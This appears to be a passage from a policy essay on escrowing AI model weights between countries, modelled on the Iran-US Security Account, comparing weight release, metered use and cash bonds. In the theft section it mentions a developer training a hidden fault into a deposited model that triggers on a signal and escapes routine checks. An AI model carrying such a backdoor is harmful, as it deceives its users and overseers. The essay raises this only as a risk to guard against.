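The closest thing to a working example involves ordinary software. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft announced commitments to its European customers, some of whom feared that Washington might use American cloud services against them. Brad Smith, the company's president, promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if needed. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* noted that he had not specified which code he meant. Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft’s new “European digital commitments”*, dismissed the commitments as the appearance of meaningful action. He works for Cleura, a rival cloud company, but his criticism has some merit. Smith's promise names nobody to decide when the partners need the code, whereas the tribunal in The Hague decided when the Security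 Account had to pay.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more ambitious. It proposes that the United States and eight allies develop advanced AI together and ban large training runs outside the project. The nine founders would encrypt the weights and divide them among themselves, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Countries outside the project that stopped training advanced models would get cheap, restricted access over the internet.

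This would make it hard for the United States to take the model for itself, which is the purpose of dividing the weights. It would do less for a country that fears losing access. Releasing the weights would take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, so six other founders could have enough pieces to decrypt the model but no right to release it without American consent. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each could use one alone, an outside country's access would depend on nine governments instead of one.

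*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for allies to share a jointly built model. A central operator could serve users in every member country, or each country could have a licensed company or agency that held the weights and ran the model itself. The second arrangement protects much better against a cutoff, since the supplier could withhold only updates, but it also puts a copy of the weights in every member country.

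In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss an escrow for a different promise, in which the United States would place money, other assets or computing power with a third party and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that the United States might behave well only until it got the deposit back. They also doubt that any politically acceptable sum would matter to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and such a country might be able to take the deposit by force. They suggest, among other things, keeping American AI chips abroad indefinitely, where Americans could use them remotely and the host country could seize them after a violation. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to an escrow today.

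None of these proposals appears to cite the Security Account or its tribunal. Forethought's proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the account's history. Nobody has tried such an escrow with a leading AI model.

### A custodian that can guard and run a model

In 1981 an Algerian bank gave the payment instructions and a Dutch bank held the money. A similar division would suit model weights. The depositary could hold the encrypted model and half of the key, and the escrow agent the other half, so that neither could use or leak the model alone.

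The depositary would have a much harder job than the Dutch bank. It would need a data centre, engineers and enough security to keep out foreign intelligence services. The Settlement Bank charged $1.8 million a year to hold a deposit that earned interest, whereas AI chips use a lot of electricity and lose value as better ones appear. Theft would also be harder to detect than at a bank, because a thief could copy the model and leave the original in place.

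Special hardware may eventually help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that can run a model without letting the operator read its weights. It finds the methods for basic tests of a model nearly solved in theory, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Until that changes, the custodian would also have to rely on guards, vetted staff and isolation from the internet. Isolation is difficult when the custodian also has to serve users.

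The custodian would also have to check what it received, which is harder with model weights than with dollars because a developer could deposit an older model under a new name. The same report suggests repeating earlier tests on a model in public use to see whether it performs like the version that evaluators examined. A custodian could similarly compare how the deposited copy and the developer's public service answer the same questions. This would expose a crude substitution, but it would not reveal a stronger model that the developer used internally and had never released.

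The developer would also have to deposit its safeguards with the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, depends partly on separate filters that block dangerous requests. A custodian with the weights and no filters would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. The developer would have to keep the deposited safeguards current, perhaps by updating them every few weeks. In June, Anthropic had to build a new filter in less than three weeks.

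The Dutch treaty with the United States kept the Security Account's investments out of both American and Iranian territory. An AI escrow would need the same rule for its data centre. But a data centre anywhere would probably use American-designed chips, and the US government could block the sale of replacements. The custodian should therefore stock spare chips before the arrangement begins.

### The first deposit and its replacements

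A country that closes its AI programme loses researchers to other jobs and falls further behind every month. It should not have to close the programme until the custodian has received a model, verified it and run it for the recipient's users for several weeks.

In 1981, Iran and the United States gave themselves 30 days to arrange the Security Account but took seven months, partly because nobody approached the Netherlands until May. An AI escrow should have its custodian, treaties and operating contract ready before either side's duties start. The recipient could also give up its programme in stages. It might stop large training runs after the first deposit but keep its chips and staff until the second and third had arrived on time.

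Depositing new models would serve the same purpose as Iran's new deposits. The refill clause of the Technical Agreement, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal quoted in Case A28, sets no deadline and no penalty, but its trigger was a good one because nobody could dispute the balance. For weights, the best trigger is probably a date. A trigger based on the deposited model's capability would require somebody to measure it, and the two governments would argue about the measurement.

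How often weights are deposited should depend on what the recipient can get elsewhere. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight models, which anyone could download and run, as ORF Middle East noted. If open models trail the best closed ones by nine months, a ten-month-old deposit is worth less than a model the recipient could download for free. Annual deposits would then leave the recipient without useful security for three months of every year.

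Interest covered more than half of the Security Account's refills up to 1992, but a model held in escrow does not generate a newer one in the way that money earns interest. The recipient or the custodian could train an old model further for particular tasks, as the licensed companies could in the 2025 proposal, but this would not turn it into the developer's latest model.

### Releasing access without the supplier's consent

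Once the tribunal made an award, its president notified the Algerian bank, and Iran had no part in the payment. An AI escrow could copy this, provided the custodian already had everything needed to run the model. If the deposited model had to contact the developer's servers for a licence check or a filter, the developer could still switch it off.

Speed is a bigger problem. The Esso companies waited almost 17 months for the award even after settling their claims, whereas the June cutoff was over in 19 days. The tribunal could compensate a creditor for late payment with interest, but if a power company suffers a break-in while cut off from its best security software, regaining access later does not undo the damage. The decision to restore access would therefore have to come within hours or days.

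That may be possible, since a loss of access is much easier to prove than a breach of a construction contract. The custodian could send test requests from the recipient's territory every hour and record any failures. Algeria could similarly certify the hostages' departure in January 1981 without holding a trial.

The reason for the cutoff is harder to judge. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw must be able to withdraw a model, and a government may have a sound reason to demand it. One possible rule would allow any withdrawal that treated the supplier's own citizens the same way. In June 2026, the result would have depended on whether the rule was applied to the government's order or to its effect on users. The order discriminated against foreigners from the first evening. But Anthropic had cut off all users, so a test based on users' access would have found equal treatment until 26 June,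 when some American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

The wording of the order is the better evidence, because the recipient fears a discriminatory order. The supplier's government would have to promise to show such orders to the panel that decides the case. While the panel deliberated, the custodian could run the previously deposited weights, which would presumably lack whatever flaw had caused the alarm. Similarly, when a filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, an older model answers it.

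### Immunity, export licences and closing

The Dutch treaties and the bailiff ban protected the Security Account from Iran's creditors. A host country would have to protect deposited weights from a wider range of people. An author who thought a developer had trained a model on stolen books might ask a local court to impound the weights, and the police might want to search the data centre after a crime. The host government might also be tempted to copy the weights itself. If the Netherlands had taken Iran's billion dollars, the balance would have shown it, but a government could copy a model stored in its territory and deny having done so.

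The supplier's own law matters at least as much. A developer would need permission to send its weights abroad, much as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York needed a Treasury regulation to sign the Security Account's contract. The permission should be irrevocable, unlike the licence under which Dames & Moore obtained the attachment it later lost. Revoking an export licence could stop new deposits and make it illegal for American engineers to help the custodian, though it could not bring back weights already sent abroad.

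The custodian would also want protection from lawsuits. In Case A1, the tribunal made both governments liable for the full amount of any loss that the account caused the Dutch banks. Governments might hesitate to accept the same liability for weights, because criminals could use a leaked model to do damage far beyond the cost of running the escrow.

Iran can use any money left over when the account closes under Paragraph 7, but a developer gains nothing when a custodian closes an escrow by returning a copy of a model the developer still has. The developer needs assurance that no other copy exists. The custodian could destroy its keys and storage devices in front of inspectors, although this would not rule out a copy made earlier. The custodian should also delete each old model once a newer one has passed its tests, to limit what a leak could expose.

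The end date matters more to the recipient. If the escrow expires after ten years, the supplier can wait and cut the country off in the eleventh, much as Patell and Guest feared with their deposit. A notice period would reduce this risk. If the recipient needs four years to rebuild a programme, the supplier should have to give at least four years' notice and keep making deposits until the end.

### Three designs

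After a wrongful cutoff, the custodian could hand over the weights, let the recipient use the model on the custodian's computers, or pay money from a bond.

| | Release of the weights | Metered use | Cash bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Its own copy of the model | A fixed amount of use each day | Payment for lost access |
| Can it be partial? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Can a later ruling reverse it? | No | Yes, by ending the use | Yes, by a refund |
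| Computers needed | The recipient's | The custodian's | None |
| Main weakness | Copies can spread | Limited capacity | The money can run out |

Releasing the weights gives the strongest protection because nobody can cut the recipient off from a copy it holds, though the recipient still needs enough chips to run it. But release is out of proportion to most breaches. A tribunal can award $3 million on a $10 million claim, but it cannot usefully release 30% of a model. Judges might also be reluctant to order release. In Case A28, the tribunal would not even order Iran to move money into an account that Iran owned. The supplier would know that a panel that could only release a powerful model forever or do nothing would often do nothing.

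Metered use avoids the worst of these problems because the recipient never receives the weights, the filters stay in place, and the custodian can end the service when the supplier restores its own. Capacity is the main limit. If a country normally makes ten million requests a day and the custodian can handle two million, its government has to decide whether hospitals, banks or the power grid get priority.

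The custodian could handle part of the country's ordinary traffic all the time. Users would then test the escrow every day, and their fees would help pay for the chips. Patell and Guest's plan to keep American chips abroad has the same attraction, because the depositor can keep using what it has pledged.

A cash bond is closest to the Security Account, which paid every award in full. The bond needs no data centre and creates no new copy of the model. If it paid out at a fixed daily rate, the panel would not have to calculate what a hospital had lost by going without AI. But the recipient gave up its own programme to get access, and money replaces that access only if somebody else sells a comparable model. The bond would also have to grow, because a sum that hurts the supplier today might be trivial after several years of AI-driven growth.

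Metered use backed by a bond looks like the best combination. The computers would provide some service within hours, and the bond would pay for what they could not handle. Releasing the weights might still serve as a last resort against a permanent cutoff, but only for a model the supplier would accept making public.

### The danger of theft and spread

Any escrow of weights creates at least one more place to steal them from. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with open weights, points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release and that users can retrain it to get around its safeguards. It recommends releasing models in tiers, based on how widely each can be safely shared. Forethought concedes that adding countries to a project could make its secrets harder to protect.

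A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that a project could limit its membership, impose strict security and give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights. It adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to build, and perhaps publish, advanced AI of their own. The same argument supports an escrow, because one extra copy of the weights in a well-guarded vault may be less dangerous than another national AI programme with its own models, staff and risk of leaks.

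This reply is convincing only for a recipient country that could otherwise have built a leading model. For any other country, the escrow adds a target without removing a national programme, so a supplier worried about theft would do better to offer that country a cash bond.

Depositing only older models would make a theft less harmful but the escrow less useful, because if a model is safe to lose, the recipient could usually download an equally good one for free. Metered use eases this conflict by letting the recipient benefit from a recent model without holding its weights. The custodian still holds them, however, so they could still be stolen.

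The supplier might also attack the escrow. Patell and Guest worried about a depositor stealing its assets back. A developer has no need to steal a model it already has, but its government might want to disable the custodian's copy during a dispute. The government could disrupt the data centre with a cyberattack, or have the developer train a hidden fault into the model beforehand. Regular use would reveal a model that worked badly, but probably not a fault designed to appear on a signal. The recipient should therefore keep a modest fallback of its own, such as an open model and enough chips to run essential services.

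### Two missed deposits

In a hypothetical case, country B has stopped training advanced models, and in return a developer in country A must deposit its newest model with a custodian every 1 January and 1 July. The developer makes the 1 January 2030 deposit but misses those due on 1 July 2030 and 1 January 2031. Open models are nine months behind the developer's best, so from about 1 October 2030 the deposited model is no better than a freely available one.

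Suppose a panel responds as the tribunal did in Case A28, with a finding but no order. The tribunal took more than seven years, but suppose this panel takes only three months from the first missed date. On 1 October it declares A in breach and writes that it expects A to comply. B still has an obsolete model, and the developer misses the January deposit as well. The finding helps B only if the treaty attaches a consequence to it, such as the right to start training again.

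An order to deliver the missing model would be clearer, but the panel would have no more power to enforce it than the tribunal had in Case A33. And if A's government had banned the export, a developer ordered to deliver the model could not obey without breaking the law at home. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, even though it disagreed with it. The duty to deposit should therefore fall on A's government, which can lift its own ban.

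Even a willing government could find this harder than refilling the Security Account, which any dollars could do, because only the developer has its newest model. The treaty could make it easier by accepting a comparable model from another company in A.

Suppose that A's government has also placed $500 million with the custodian, and that B receives $1 million a day for each missing deposit. By 1 January 2031, B has received $184 million. Two deposits are now missing, so the rate doubles, and B receives another $180 million by 1 April. The remaining $136 million lasts 68 days, until 8 June. Throughout this time, the custodian only has to check the date and whether a valid model has arrived.

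Of the three remedies, only the automatic penalty gives B anything without A's cooperation. But it could also punish an honest developer that had held back a model because of a dangerous flaw. The panel could correct that mistake by ordering B to repay the money, though B might refuse. Automatic release of the weights would be much harder to justify, because no ruling could undo it.

A might still decide to miss deposits and accept the penalty. At the higher rate that is $730 million a year, which could be a small sum to a government that wanted to keep a lead in AI. When the bond ran out in June, B would be in much the same position as the American claimants after 1992, waiting for the other side to make a new deposit.

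The treaty could therefore add a consequence that needs neither A's money nor its consent. After one missed deposit, B could resume training, and after two, B's promise not to build advanced AI could lapse altogether. The drafters would have to write this in from the start. The Accords had no such clause, and in Case A33 the tribunal refused to suspend Iran's claims as a way of making it pay. The threat would weaken with time. After keeping its promise for ten years, B would have few researchers with recent experience, and A would know how long B needed to catch up.
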